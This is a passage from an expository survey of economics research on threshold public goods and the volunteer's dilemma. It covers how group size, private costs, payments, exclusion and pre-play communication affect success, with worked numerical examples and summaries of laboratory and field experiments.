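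Anyone whose cost is above 0.44 expects a payoff of 0.36 in a group of two and 0.64 in a group of ten. Even in the example with costs between 0.35 and 0.45, where success drops from 75 to 59 percent, average welfare rises slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, because each member rarely has to do the work. In Diekmann's original game, where everyone has the same cost c, group size doesn't affect the expected payoff. It is always v − c, the same as a member would get by volunteering every time.

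In the limit the price falls to the lowest possible cost. Everyone's payoff then approaches what a single person with that cost would get alone, and Battaglini and Palfrey point out that such a person has no free-rider problem. They present the study of welfare as a departure from earlier work on the volunteer's dilemma, which looked at the probability of success. However, Nöldeke and Peña cite a forerunner, a 2002 paper by Johnson that allowed for private costs and benefits and found that payoffs rise with group size, while the effect on the probability of success is ambiguous.

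Measuring welfare per head makes large groups look somewhat better than they are. With uniform costs, free riding lowers the total welfare of a group of ten by about 1.4, compared with always sending the person with the lowest cost, and that of a group of 100 by about 3.1. The loss per member shrinks from 0.14 to 0.03, but the total loss more than doubles because every failure deprives 100 people of the benefit. The result also depends on the threshold staying at one. When the path-clearing group doubled from three to six and the threshold doubled with it, welfare fell from 0.183 per head to zero.

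### Why a harder project can be more likely to succeed

Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021), in *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, found that a higher threshold usually helps valuable projects, whereas it has only done harm in the results so far. They use the same model as above, with private costs and no refunds, and compare projects that need different numbers of contributors. The table gives the best equilibrium for three neighbours with uniform costs, first with the usual benefit of 0.8 and then with a benefit of 4, which is four times the highest possible cost.

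| Workers needed | Success when v = 0.8 | Success when v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 96% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

When the job needs all three neighbours and each expects the other two to come, each is certain to be pivotal, and with a benefit of 4 even a neighbour with a cost of 1 will go. When the job needs fewer than three, neighbours with high costs may stay at home in the hope that the others will do it. In the two-person job, the equation 1 = 8(1 − c*) gives a cutoff of 0.875, so each neighbour stays at home 12.5 percent of the time. In the one-person job, each stays at home 39 percent of the time. The one-person job can be done despite two absences instead of one, but absences are so much more common that it is still more likely to go undone.

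Raising the benefit widens the gap. For the two-person job, each neighbour stays at home with probability 1/(2v), and the job fails when at least two stay at home, so the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/v². For the one-person job, the probability of staying at home is close to 1/√v when v is large, and the job fails only when all three stay at home, so the failure rate falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/v^1.5. Dziuda and colleagues prove the general result that, once the benefit is large enough, a group with fewer members to spare (a smaller n − m) is more likely to succeed. When the benefit is small, easier projects do better, as intuition suggests.

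"Large enough" can be a demanding condition. Among the three neighbours, the two-person job becomes more likely to succeed than the one-person job only when v exceeds about 2.6. The three-person job goes from certain failure to certain success as soon as v reaches 1, the highest possible cost.

The result also requires that extremely high costs be rare. It holds if costs have an upper limit, as they do here, or if the upper tail of the distribution thins out at least as fast as an exponential one. If the tail shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/x^α, projects with fewer members to spare still do better when the benefit is large, provided α is above 1. If α is below 1, the tail is fatter than that of the Cauchy distribution, and easier projects do better even when the benefit is large. Some members' costs are then so high that no realistic benefit would persuade them to contribute, and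 a group that needs everyone can't succeed without them. Tails that fat imply an infinite average cost, so this exception is unlikely to matter much in practice.

A more practical worry is that a group may not reach these equilibria, which are the best ones. In the three-person job with v = 4, a neighbour's best cutoff is four times the square of the cutoff they expect the others to use. If they expect anything below 0.25, their own cutoff will be lower still, and participation eventually falls to zero. The three-person job therefore depends on neighbours already trusting one another to turn up, whereas in the two-person job any small amount of expected participation encourages more.

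Dziuda and colleagues conclude that a government grant can make a valuable project less likely to succeed when it covers part of the project and so reduces the number of private contributors needed. With v = 4, paying for one of the three workers would lower the neighbours' chance of success from 100 to 96 percent and their welfare per head, excluding the cost of the grant, from 3.50 to 3.45. Paying for two would lower the chance of success further, to 94 percent, but raise welfare to 3.58 because the neighbours would do much less of the work.

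## Why payments fail in large voluntary groups, and when they do not, 1989 to 2004

Balanced transfers let the three neighbours clear their path every time without anyone opting out. Two papers from 1989 and 1990 showed that payments help much less in a large group whose members can refuse to take part.

### Two theorems about consent

Both papers challenged Ronald Coase's idea that people affected by a decision will bargain their way to the efficient outcome if bargaining itself costs nothing. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, considered a firm that wants to build a polluting plant in a town. Each resident would suffer some damage, and only that resident knows how much. The damages are independent draws from a known distribution, and the plant's revenue is proportional to the number of residents. The firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies,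 for every combination of reported damages, whether it will build and what it will pay. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. Every resident has a veto, so the offer must leave each of them no worse off on average, however large their damage. Rob found conditions under which the probability that the firm builds the plant goes to zero as the town grows, even if the plant's revenue would exceed the damage.

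Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result. A group must decide whether to adopt a proposal, and adoption requires everyone's agreement. Each member gains or loses from adoption by an amount that only they know, and these amounts are again independent. As the group grows, the probability that it adopts an efficient proposal goes to zero. This can happen even when everyone knows in advance that adoption is efficient. Rob assumed a profit-maximizing firm, but this theorem applies whatever the organizer's aims, and covers every mechanism that is incentive compatible, satisfies the interim participation constraint and needs no outside money. It requires that the cost grow in proportion to the group and that the proposal be unaffordable if every member has the least favourable type.

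Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the two results by who holds the property rights. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm must compensate them, and they overstate the harm to get more. If the firm has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and they understate the harm to pay less. In both cases, a resident who lies is sure to gain and runs only a small risk of spoiling the deal for everyone. As the town grows, that risk shrinks while the gain stays the same.

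### How little one report can matter

Suppose a group can buy a good that costs 0.25 per member. Each member values the good at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Members who value it at 0 will pay nothing. Members who value it at 1 could claim to value it at 0, so the group can charge them only for how much an honest report raises the chance of getting the good. If it raises the chance from 50 to 58 percent, the most the group can charge is 0.08.

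Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, bounded the average size of such effects under any rule a group might use. Their bound can be derived for this example by scoring each high report as +1 and each low report as −1. A member's influence is the difference that a high report makes to the chance of going ahead. It equals twice the average of the product of the member's score and the probability, given all the reports, that the group goes ahead. Summed over members, influence is twice the average of the product of the total score and that probability. This is largest under majority rule, where the group goes ahead when the total score is positive and not when it is negative. Total influence then equals the average gap between the numbers of high and low reports, about 0.8√n, so the average influence of a member is at most about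 0.8/√n. That is 0.08 in a group of 100 and 0.008 in a group of 10,000.

On average, half the members place a high value on the good, so a group of n members can raise at most about 0.4√n. A group of 100 can raise 4 towards a cost of 25, and a group of 10,000 can raise 40 towards a cost of 2,500. Since average revenue must cover average spending, the larger group can buy the good at most 1.6 percent of the time.

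Even that is too optimistic, because under majority rule the group raises the most money but also buys the good half the time. The group does best by going ahead only if at least K members report a high value. It can charge each of them 1 when there are exactly K, since each is then pivotal, and nothing when there are more. The table shows the highest chance of success under this rule, if the group may also draw lots when it is one high report short.

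| Members | Chance that the good is worth its cost | Highest chance that the group can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With 100 members, the values add up to 50 on average, twice the cost, yet the group almost always goes without.

These calculations assume that the organizer knows the distribution of values. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, drops this assumption and considers a profit-maximizing firm that guards against the worst cases first, then the next worst, and so on. Only one mechanism meets this standard, and it too fails in large groups. If the good costs 0.5 per member and 90 of 100 members value it at 1, the good is worth 90 and costs 50, but the firm produces it with at most 0.1 percent probability. The probability becomes substantial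 only when nearly everyone has a high value.

### The virtual cost of work

In the threshold model, everyone values success equally and the private information concerns costs. Let a(c) be the probability that a member with cost c has to work, P the probability of success, and U(c) the member's expected payoff, including any transfers. A member who reports a cost slightly higher than the true one, by an amount d, gets what a member with the higher cost would get, and also saves d whenever they have to work. Honesty must pay at least as well. Expected payoffs must therefore fall at the rate a(c) as costs rise, which gives

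U(c) = U(1) + ∫ a(x) dx, with x running from c to 1.

In the average payoff over all members, a(x) counts once for every member whose cost is below x, and these make up a share F(x) of the group. The average payoff is therefore U(1) + ∫ a(x)F(x) dx, with x now running from 0 to 1. Since transfers cancel out within the group, the average payoff must also equal the benefit minus the cost of the work, vP − ∫ c a(c) f(c) dc, where f is the density of costs. Setting the two equal gives

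U(1) = vP − ∫ [c + F(c)/f(c)] a(c) f(c) dc.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual cost. To get work from a member with cost c, the group has to cover c and also pay more to everyone with a lower cost, because they could have claimed a cost of c. The second term, F(c)/f(c), measures this extra expense. Members with the highest cost have the lowest payoff, so everyone is willing to join if U(1) is at least zero. A voluntary group can therefore finance the work only if the benefit covers the virtual cost.

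When costs are uniformly distributed, F(c)/f(c) equals c, so the virtual cost is 2c. The two lowest costs among the three neighbours sum to 0.75 on average, so the corresponding virtual costs sum to 1.5. Subtracting this from the total benefit of 2.4 leaves 0.9, or 0.30 per neighbour, which is what a neighbour with a cost of 1 expected under the balanced transfers.

In the earlier example of a very large group that needs two thirds of its members to contribute, the work cost 0.222 per member, and its virtual cost equalled the payments of 0.444 per member. When v is between 0.222 and 0.444, the project is worthwhile but the group cannot finance it.

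The gap widens gradually as groups grow. If v is 0.4, three neighbours who need two workers can succeed up to 78 percent of the time by giving up when the costs turn out too high. A group of 30 that needs 20 can succeed about 60 percent of the time, a group of 300 about 10 percent, and a group of 3,000 almost never. The average cost varies less in larger groups, so it is rarely low enough to justify the work. The same effect helps a group whose benefit is just above 0.444. If v is 0.47, three neighbours can succeed 95 percent of the time, but a group of 30 can succeed every time.

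Rob's town is a harsher case because the plant harms every resident and the firm cannot choose who bears the damage. The average virtual cost over a whole population always equals the highest possible cost, which follows from integrating cf(c) + F(c) from 0 to 1. Damages distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per resident, but in a large town the firm has to pay each resident 1. Suppose the plant would earn 0.8 per resident. A profit-maximizing firm builds only when the average virtual cost is below 0.8, which requires average damage below 0.4. This happens 40 percent of the time with one resident, 14 percent with ten, and about once in 4,000 times with a hundred.

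The same distinction explains why Battaglini and Palfrey find that Mailath and Postlewaite's worst-case assumption, translated into the threshold model, amounts to v being less than m/n, the required share. With a required share of two thirds, the cutoff for v is 0.667 instead of 0.444. In Mailath and Postlewaite's setting, approving the project gives each person a gain or loss that depends only on that person's type, and nobody can shift the burden to someone who would mind it less. The same is true of the path-clearing group under a random draft. Each member works with probability two thirds whatever their cost, so the virtual cost is two thirds of 1. An organizer who can pay members, however, can recruit those with the lowest costs.

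The difference matters when v is between these two values. At v = 0.5, a draft would drive away members with costs above 0.75. But a large group could offer each worker slightly more than 0.667 and charge every member slightly more than 0.444. Enough people would volunteer, and even those who only paid would gain about 0.05. Battaglini and Palfrey say that strong organizations with constant returns fail completely unless v exceeds the required share. With uniformly distributed costs, this is true of the random draft but not of the best scheme with payments.

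### When the cost per head falls

The theorems assume that a group twice as large has to pay twice as much for the good. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig 2003) assumes instead that the cost does not depend on how many people enjoy the good, as with a radio broadcast. It keeps the conditions of incentive compatibility and voluntary participation but reaches the opposite result, that if the efficient quantity has an upper limit, the quantity the group can provide approaches the efficient quantity as the group grows. An earlier version, *The Impact of the Number of Participants…* (Hellwig 2001), adds that having more participants is always beneficial under these conditions.

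The example with values of 0 and 1 shows why. If the good costs 0.75 in total, three members can still buy it 71 percent of the time, but ten can now buy it 87 percent of the time, a hundred 97 percent, and a thousand 99 percent. Each member's influence still shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√n, so the total the group can raise grows like √n while the cost stays the same.

Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, showed that if the total cost grows faster than √n, where n is the group size, the probability of provision goes to zero under any scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy, leaves nobody worse off and covers its cost on average. If the cost grows more slowly than √n, they found schemes whose probability of provision goes to one. Under these schemes, the group provides the good if the reported values add up to at least their expected total minus an allowance. The allowance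 must grow slightly faster than √n, so that the group almost always succeeds, but not so fast that members almost never affect the decision. The organizer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

For instance, a group of 10,000 expects 5,000 members to have high values. If it requires 4,860 high reports, it succeeds 99.7 percent of the time and raises 0.77 on average, just above the cost of 0.75. But members pay only when there are exactly 4,860 high reports, which happens about once in 6,300 cases. Each member who reported a high value then pays 1. In every other case somebody else has to advance the cost. The group could avoid this by charging 0.00015 for every high report, but honesty would then be best only on average, and members would have to respond to a tiny chance of being pivotal. As Green and Laffont had observed about their own scheme in the 1970s, members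 of a large group lose almost nothing by answering carelessly.

Falling costs help less when the efficient quantity has no upper limit. Hellwig examined isoelastic benefit and cost functions, meaning that a one percent increase in quantity always changes each by a fixed percentage. As the group grows, it then provides a larger quantity but a smaller fraction of the efficient one, because the money it can raise grows more slowly than total willingness to pay, which is proportional to n.

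In the threshold model, the corresponding case is increasing returns. If the required share falls to 10 percent and costs are uniform, the virtual cost of using the members with the lowest costs is 0.1² = 0.01 per member, so almost any benefit exceeds it. Once the share is below v, the group does not need payments if it can compel people picked in a random draft to contribute.

### Shutting out those who do not pay

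Some goods, such as cable television, parks, databases and recorded music, can serve any number of people at no extra cost, but people can still be kept out. Paul Samuelson had asked why anyone should be kept from watching a programme that costs nothing more to show them. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, which appeared in print in 2004, answers that exclusion makes people pay. Under exclusion, people who understate their value to pay less risk losing access to the good, and this risk does not shrink as the group grows.

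Norman studied the case in which Mailath and Postlewaite's groups fail, where the cost is proportional to the number of people. In large groups, a fixed entry fee does almost as well as the best scheme that is incentive compatible, voluntary and self-financing. The organizer announces a fee, provides the good if enough people are willing to pay it, and admits only those people. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the fees always cover the cost, and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. If identifiable groups such as students tend to have different values, the organizer should charge them different fees.

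Suppose people's values for the good are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the good costs 0.16 per person. If the fee is e, a share 1 − e of the population pays it, which raises e(1 − e) per head, so a fee of 0.2 is just enough in a very large group. A smaller group needs a higher fee in case fewer people pay than expected. With 100 people and a fee of 0.25, at least 64 must pay to cover the total cost of 16. On average 75 will, and the group gets the good more than 99 percent of the time. If the group could not exclude anyone, it would get the good less than 1 percent of the time under the best voluntary scheme.

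The remaining loss comes from the people the fee keeps out. In the very large group, net benefits are 0.32 per head with a fee of 0.2, compared with 0.34 if everyone had access. Norman shows that such losses do not disappear as the group grows, because somebody has to pay and any fee that raises money excludes someone. A fee can raise at most 0.25 per head here, when it is set at 0.5, but the good is worth 0.5 per head. If the good costs between 0.25 and 0.5 per head, the group will almost never get it, even though it is worth more than it costs.

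A profit-maximizing monopolist would charge 0.5. In a large group, the monopolist provides the good in the same cases as a benevolent organizer but excludes half the people instead of a fifth, and net benefits fall to 0.215 per head. Norman finds that the two provide the good in the same cases only when it is a single indivisible unit. If the quantity can vary, the monopolist also provides too little.

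Norman's fee becomes optimal only in the limit, as the group grows. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2025) model each person as a negligible part of the group from the start and find that a posted price is exactly optimal. They also study what happens when people contribute in kind.

### When members' costs are related

Rob, like Mailath and Postlewaite, assumed that one person's damage or value gives no information about anyone else's. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, considered a plant whose effects are uncertain, so residents who are harmed have reason to think others are too. The organizer can then check each report against the rest. Earlier work on auctions had shown that any correlation lets an organizer remove the advantage of private information, but only through bets that may require enormous payments from the participants.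 Pesendorfer ruled out such bets by requiring that residents never pay anything.

Suppose that each resident's damage is either 0 or 1, and that the share of the population who would suffer is equally likely to be anything from none to all. In a town of 100, the firm promises every resident 50.5 if all 100 report damage. If anyone reports no damage, those who report damage get nothing. A resident who suffers sees a 2 in 101 chance that the other 99 will all report damage, so the promise is worth 1 on average. A resident who does not suffer sees only a 1 in 5,050 chance, so lying would bring 0.01 on average. The firm can therefore get the unharmed residents to report honestly by paying them 0.01 each. If damages were independent, it would have to pay them about 1 each, as much as the residents who suffer.

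Pesendorfer proves that the firm in a large town can build whenever building is efficient. The impossibility theorem is therefore fragile in this respect, but the remedy is fragile too, because both the organizer and the residents must know exactly how damages are related, and residents must accept a small chance of a large payment as full compensation. In the example, residents who suffer damage will nearly always receive no money.

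### Weakening or removing the veto

Neeman proposed dividing the rights between the two sides. Suppose the firm may produce up to some intermediate level without anyone's consent but needs every resident's consent to go further. Residents then have a reason to overstate the harm, because they might be compensated for extra pollution, and a reason to understate it, because they might have to pay for a reduction. With the right starting level, these motives can offset each other enough for voluntary bargaining to reach the efficient outcome. That level depends on preferences and beliefs that lawmakers do not know precisely, but when one level works, a range of levels usually does, so small errors need not matter. When no level works, Neeman finds that a well-chosen one still keeps the necessary coercion small.

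A government that can compel everyone to contribute faces no participation constraint, so the balanced transfers of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet give the efficient outcome in a group of any size. In papers published in 1994, 1999 and 2002, John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey showed that much simpler methods come close. Members vote on whether to provide the good, and the group provides it if the yes votes reach a preset minimum. Everyone then pays an equal share, or a lottery with equal odds decides who contributes. Norman points out that these voting schemes can do better than the entry fee because they exclude nobody and always raise enough money, but they do so by making people pay for something they may not want.

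Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so majority voting can lead to the wrong decision when the average value is close to the cost per head. For example, if values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the good costs 0.5 per head, it is worth having about half the time. With 100 members and equal cost shares, the average gain per member would be 0.0115 if the decision were always efficient. Majority voting achieves 0.0100, or 87 percent of that. The loss of 0.0015 per member shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, and is only 0.00015 with 10,000 members. If the cost is well away from the average value, a vote that requires a suitable minimum share of yes votes almost always gives the right answer in a large group.

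In Ledyard and Palfrey's model, people value the good differently but contributing costs everyone the same, so choosing contributors by lottery wastes nothing. A lottery is wasteful when costs differ, as they do in the path-clearing group. In a large group with v = 0.4 and a required share of two thirds, the 60 percent of members with costs below 0.6 would vote for a draft. The project would go ahead and bring an average gain of 0.067 per member, compared with 0.178 if the members with the lowest costs did the work. A member with a cost of 1 would lose 0.267 on average from the draft and could not refuse.

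Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, argue that compulsion solves the problem of individual honesty, but that groups can still gain by lying together. When no single report affects the decision and everyone pays the same share, nobody gains by lying alone, so the government could simply ask people what the good is worth to them. To show how a group can gain, they describe a good that costs 4 per head. Thirty percent of people value it at 10, a fraction α value it at 3, and the rest value it at 0. The good is worth its cost if α is more than one third. The people who value it at 3 lose 1 each when the government provides it, which it does because they report honestly. If they all agreed to report 0, they could stop it.

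Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2016), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, prove that a scheme which withstands such agreements, whatever people believe about one another, can depend only on how many people prefer each outcome. In the example, 30 percent are in favour whatever α is, so a vote cannot distinguish α = 0.6, when the good is worth 0.8 per head more than it costs, from α = 0.1, when it is worth 0.7 per head less.

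## What people do when they can talk first: experiments from 1983 to 2026

Many groups can neither collect fees nor enforce the result of a vote, but their members can usually talk before they act. Economists call this cheap talk when messages are free and promises are not binding. Someone who promises to help can still choose not to, so it is not obvious that talking should make any difference.

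### Naming the contributors

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports an early test. Each member of a small group could contribute a fixed sum of money, and the group received a monetary public good if enough of them did. Contributing cost everyone the same known amount, so nobody had a private cost.

The groups that could talk first worked out how many contributors they needed and agreed who would contribute. They obtained the good every time, with almost no waste. The groups that could not fell short 35 percent of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed.

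Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that naming contributors works because it makes each of them pivotal, and they all know it. But contributing is not a dominant strategy, because someone who expects another named member to back out does better to keep the money. The researchers expected unreasonable members to become a bigger problem as groups grew, though they thought groups could adapt.

Ledyard's *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1994) reports results from a similar game that Dawes, Orbell, Simmons and van de Kragt published in 1986. Seven people had $5 each and could keep it or contribute it. All seven received $10 if at least three of them contributed, or at least five in another version. Giving up $5 for $10 makes sense only if the chance of being pivotal is at least one half. When seven people all contribute with the same probability, that chance is never more than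 about one third, so the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike has no contributions. But 51 percent contributed when the group needed three people, and 64 percent did when it needed five. If people decided independently at those rates, groups that needed three contributors would succeed 79 percent of the time, and groups that needed five would succeed 51 percent of the time.

Two variations helped show why some people kept their money. Refunding contributions when the group fell short raised contribution rates only to 61 and 65 percent. Paying non-contributors less, so that everybody ended up with $10 if the group succeeded, raised the rates to 86 and 93 percent. The hope of a free ride seems to have kept more people from contributing than the fear of wasting $5.

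### Which messages help when costs are private

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, used groups of three that needed two contributors. Each member could keep or contribute an endowment whose size only they knew. When members decided without communicating, the equilibrium model fitted their behaviour well. But Ledyard reports that in another of Palfrey and Rosenthal's three-person experiments, contributions rose when the number of contributors needed went from one to two, although the equilibrium predicted a fall.

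In a second treatment, members could first send one of two messages. They relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in choosing what to send. Costa and Moreira (2012) point out in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision* that the messages did not make the groups more efficient.

In theory, even a yes-or-no message can help. Suppose the three neighbours, with uniform private costs and a benefit of 0.8 as before, all say yes or no before deciding whether to go. In one equilibrium, those with costs up to 0.54 say yes. If exactly two say yes, both go, because each is sure to be pivotal. If fewer than two say yes, everyone stays at home and no work is wasted. If all three say yes, only two need to go, but they can't tell from the messages which two, and they fail to clear the path about a quarter of the time. Overall, the group succeeds 52 percent of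 the time, compared with 32 percent without messages.

Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, again used groups of three with a threshold of two, but made contribution costs private. They compared three message formats: binary messages, numbers from a larger set, and unrestricted text chat. They also used mechanism design to calculate the largest efficiency gain possible with each format. They found significant gains only with chat, where the gains reached the theoretical limit.

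Costa and Moreira help to explain why numbers added so little. They studied two players who must jointly cover the cost of a project and who each know only their own value for it. If reporting a higher value meant paying a larger share, some players would understate their value and leave more of the cost to their partner. Costa and Moreira proved that, as long as players report truthfully, no finite set of messages makes the project more likely than a plain yes or no. In their laboratory, players given more messages used them as if there were only two. Talking did not make the project more likely to go ahead, but it reduced the money players wasted on failed projects.

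They also describe an earlier public goods experiment with no threshold, in which face-to-face discussion and anonymous chat both strongly increased cooperation and numerical messages had no effect. The gains from chat are therefore unlikely to come from more precise information about costs. People who chat can agree on who will do what, as the groups did in 1983, but they can also make promises and appeal to fairness. These comparisons do not separate the effects of agreements, promises and appeals.

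### Larger groups that cannot talk

Most experiments on group size use the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to provide the good. Kopányi-Peuker (*Yes, I'll do it*, working paper 2018, journal version 2019) connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to form groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. Participants knew the size of their group and made a single decision. Everyone received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share predicted by the equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability.

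| People in the group | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The prediction is close only for groups of three with the lower cost. In larger groups, people volunteered many times more often than predicted, and the higher cost had no significant effect. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, although in equilibrium the chance of this is about 50 percent at the lower cost and 20 percent at the higher one. Among groups of three, 67 percent succeeded at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher one. The evidence on the largest groups is thin, since only one group of 39 and one of about 100 took part at each cost.

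In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided alone. The group still earned 90 percent of what it would have earned with exactly one volunteer. Groups of three with the same cost averaged 61 percent, because a third of those groups had no volunteer.

Kopányi-Peuker's participants had no chance to learn from experience, but those in Goeree, Holt and Smith's *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) played 20 rounds, in groups of 2 to 12. Members volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer, which the equilibrium does not predict. Quantal response equilibrium can account for both results. This model assumes people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake costs them little. If even a few percent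 of a large group volunteer by mistake, the group is likely to succeed.

*Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018) studied unequal costs that were sometimes private. The 144 students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners each round. A volunteer paid $0.20 or $0.60 to bring everyone in the group $1. The table shows the results when members knew only their own cost. Each cell gives the equilibrium prediction, then the observed rate.

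| People in the group | Low-cost members volunteer | High-cost members volunteer | Nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% / 78% | 0% / 36% | 25% / 21% |
| 6 | 55% / 60% | 0% / 11% | 30% / 18% |

Members with low costs volunteered much more often than those with high costs, so a cutoff is roughly right. But some high-cost members volunteered when none should in equilibrium, and larger groups failed slightly less often, not more often as predicted. The prediction of 55 percent is calculated as if the others' costs were independent, but in the experiment a low-cost member of a group of six always had at least two others with low costs. Allowing for this lowers the predicted rate to 42 percent and raises the predicted chance of failure to 36 percent, so the results are further from equilibrium than they appear in the table.

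When two partners knew that their costs differed, the low-cost partner volunteered 92 percent of the time and the high-cost partner 16 percent. Hiding costs raised the average rate of volunteering across all groups from 37.5 to 46.5 percent. But people who didn't know who had the low cost often duplicated one another's effort, and Healy and Pate found no gain in welfare.

### Online workers in teams of 300

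*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether people behave similarly in an ordinary job. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labour platform and paid them €0.90 each to check user comments for hate speech. They then told the workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone in the team volunteered, every member would receive a further €0.90. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, with nearly 600 workers assigned to each size.

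Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered at every team size, with no significant differences. About 93 percent of the workers could recall their team's size afterwards, so few had overlooked it. They also cared about the money. In control groups where each worker's pay depended only on their own choice, 68 percent did the second round when it paid €0.90 and 27 percent did it when it paid nothing.

These control groups suggest what purely self-interested workers would have done. If 27 percent of workers are willing to work for nothing, a team of 30 or 300 is almost certain to include at least one of them. Everyone else should then leave the job to them, so about 27 percent should volunteer. In teams of three, the rate would be about 41 percent if the other workers' costs were spread evenly. In the largest teams, more than 150 of the 300 people volunteered, although the job needed only one.

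Mistaken beliefs explain part of this. Workers in teams of 300 put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at 71 percent on average, although it was practically certain. A worker who believed they had a 29 percent chance of being pivotal would value volunteering at about €0.26, for a job that took about 15 minutes. But workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what free riding would predict. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to seem selfish, to themselves or to their employer.

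In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that volunteering had no importance beyond the bonus, and team size did have a significant effect. The equilibrium may therefore be a better guide when people see a task only as a way to earn money than when they think it worth doing. Workers' costs also mattered. Those who found the task tiring, dull, upsetting or unimportant volunteered less, although the time a worker had needed for the first round did not affect volunteering.

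### Talking in larger groups

Cox, de Geest and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, varied communication and group size (3, 7 or 21 people). Participants had private information about the value of contributing, not about its cost. Each person could keep 25 tokens or contribute them all. Each contributed token paid every member of the group the same amount, either 1.2 or 0.04 tokens with equal probability. Members received private signals about this rate that were correct 70 percent of the time. In some sessions, they could then send the others a message of "high" or "low".

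Members gain when others contribute, so those with a low signal have a reason to send "high". In equilibrium, nobody believes the messages and nobody contributes, because a high signal alone raises the expected return to only 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.852 tokens for each token contributed. If members instead follow the majority of the signals and messages they see, one lie can change what the whole group does. In a larger group, a lie reaches more people but is less likely to change the majority. Assuming that members follow the majority, Cox and colleagues calculated that lying was worth 33 percent of a member's tokens in a group of 3, 43 percent in a group of 7 and 24 percent in a group of 21. They therefore expected the most lies in groups of 7 and the fewest in groups of 21.

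Instead, members of larger groups were slightly less honest. The table shows how often members with a low signal reported it truthfully and how talking changed the contributions of members whose own signal was wrong.

| People in the group | Low signals reported truthfully | Contributed when the return was high but their signal was low: silent / talking | Contributed when the return was low but their signal was high: silent / talking |
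|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 18% / 51% | 73% / 51% |
| 7 | 75% | 19% / 66% | 78% / 40% |
| 21 | 75% | 23% / 68% | 70% / 36% |

Talking corrected many mistakes, especially in larger groups, because 20 mostly honest messages contain more information than two. This is encouraging for groups that need to find out whether a project is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about free riding, because when the return is as high as 1.2, contributors get back more than they give up even if nobody else contributes. In the path-clearing group, however, a neighbour who learns that the other two are willing to work has a better reason to stay at home.

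Evidence from a threshold game is less favourable. Cox and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Feltovich and Grossman in which group members could suggest a plan before contributing. The suggestions improved cooperation, but the improvement shrank as groups grew.

Few experiments, with or without communication, have studied large groups that need several contributors. Kopányi-Peuker notes that the threshold experiments in an overview from 2000 had at most ten people per group. A 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues considered large groups that needed more than one volunteer, and found that people were more willing to volunteer when the group needed more volunteers. But its participants answered hypothetical questions and knew they would not be paid.

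Battaglini and Palfrey observed in 2024 that most experiments with communication before contributing had used either complete information or only a few players. They left to future research a laboratory comparison of unorganized groups with a volunteer-based organization (VBO), which asks members whether they are willing to contribute, then randomly picks exactly as many volunteers as it needs, or nobody if there are too few. Bergstrom and colleagues had tested a similar rule in 2015, in a version of the volunteer's dilemma where only one volunteer, picked at random, bears the cost. Because that experiment required only one volunteer, it could not test whether such a rule produces enough volunteers when several are needed.

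## How group size decides success

A volunteer-based organization (VBO), which activates exactly m volunteers or nobody, raises the three neighbours' chance of clearing the path from 32 to 59 percent. But Battaglini and Palfrey prove that in very large groups, neither a VBO nor any other organization that relies on consent does better than having no organization.

### The two-thirds rule

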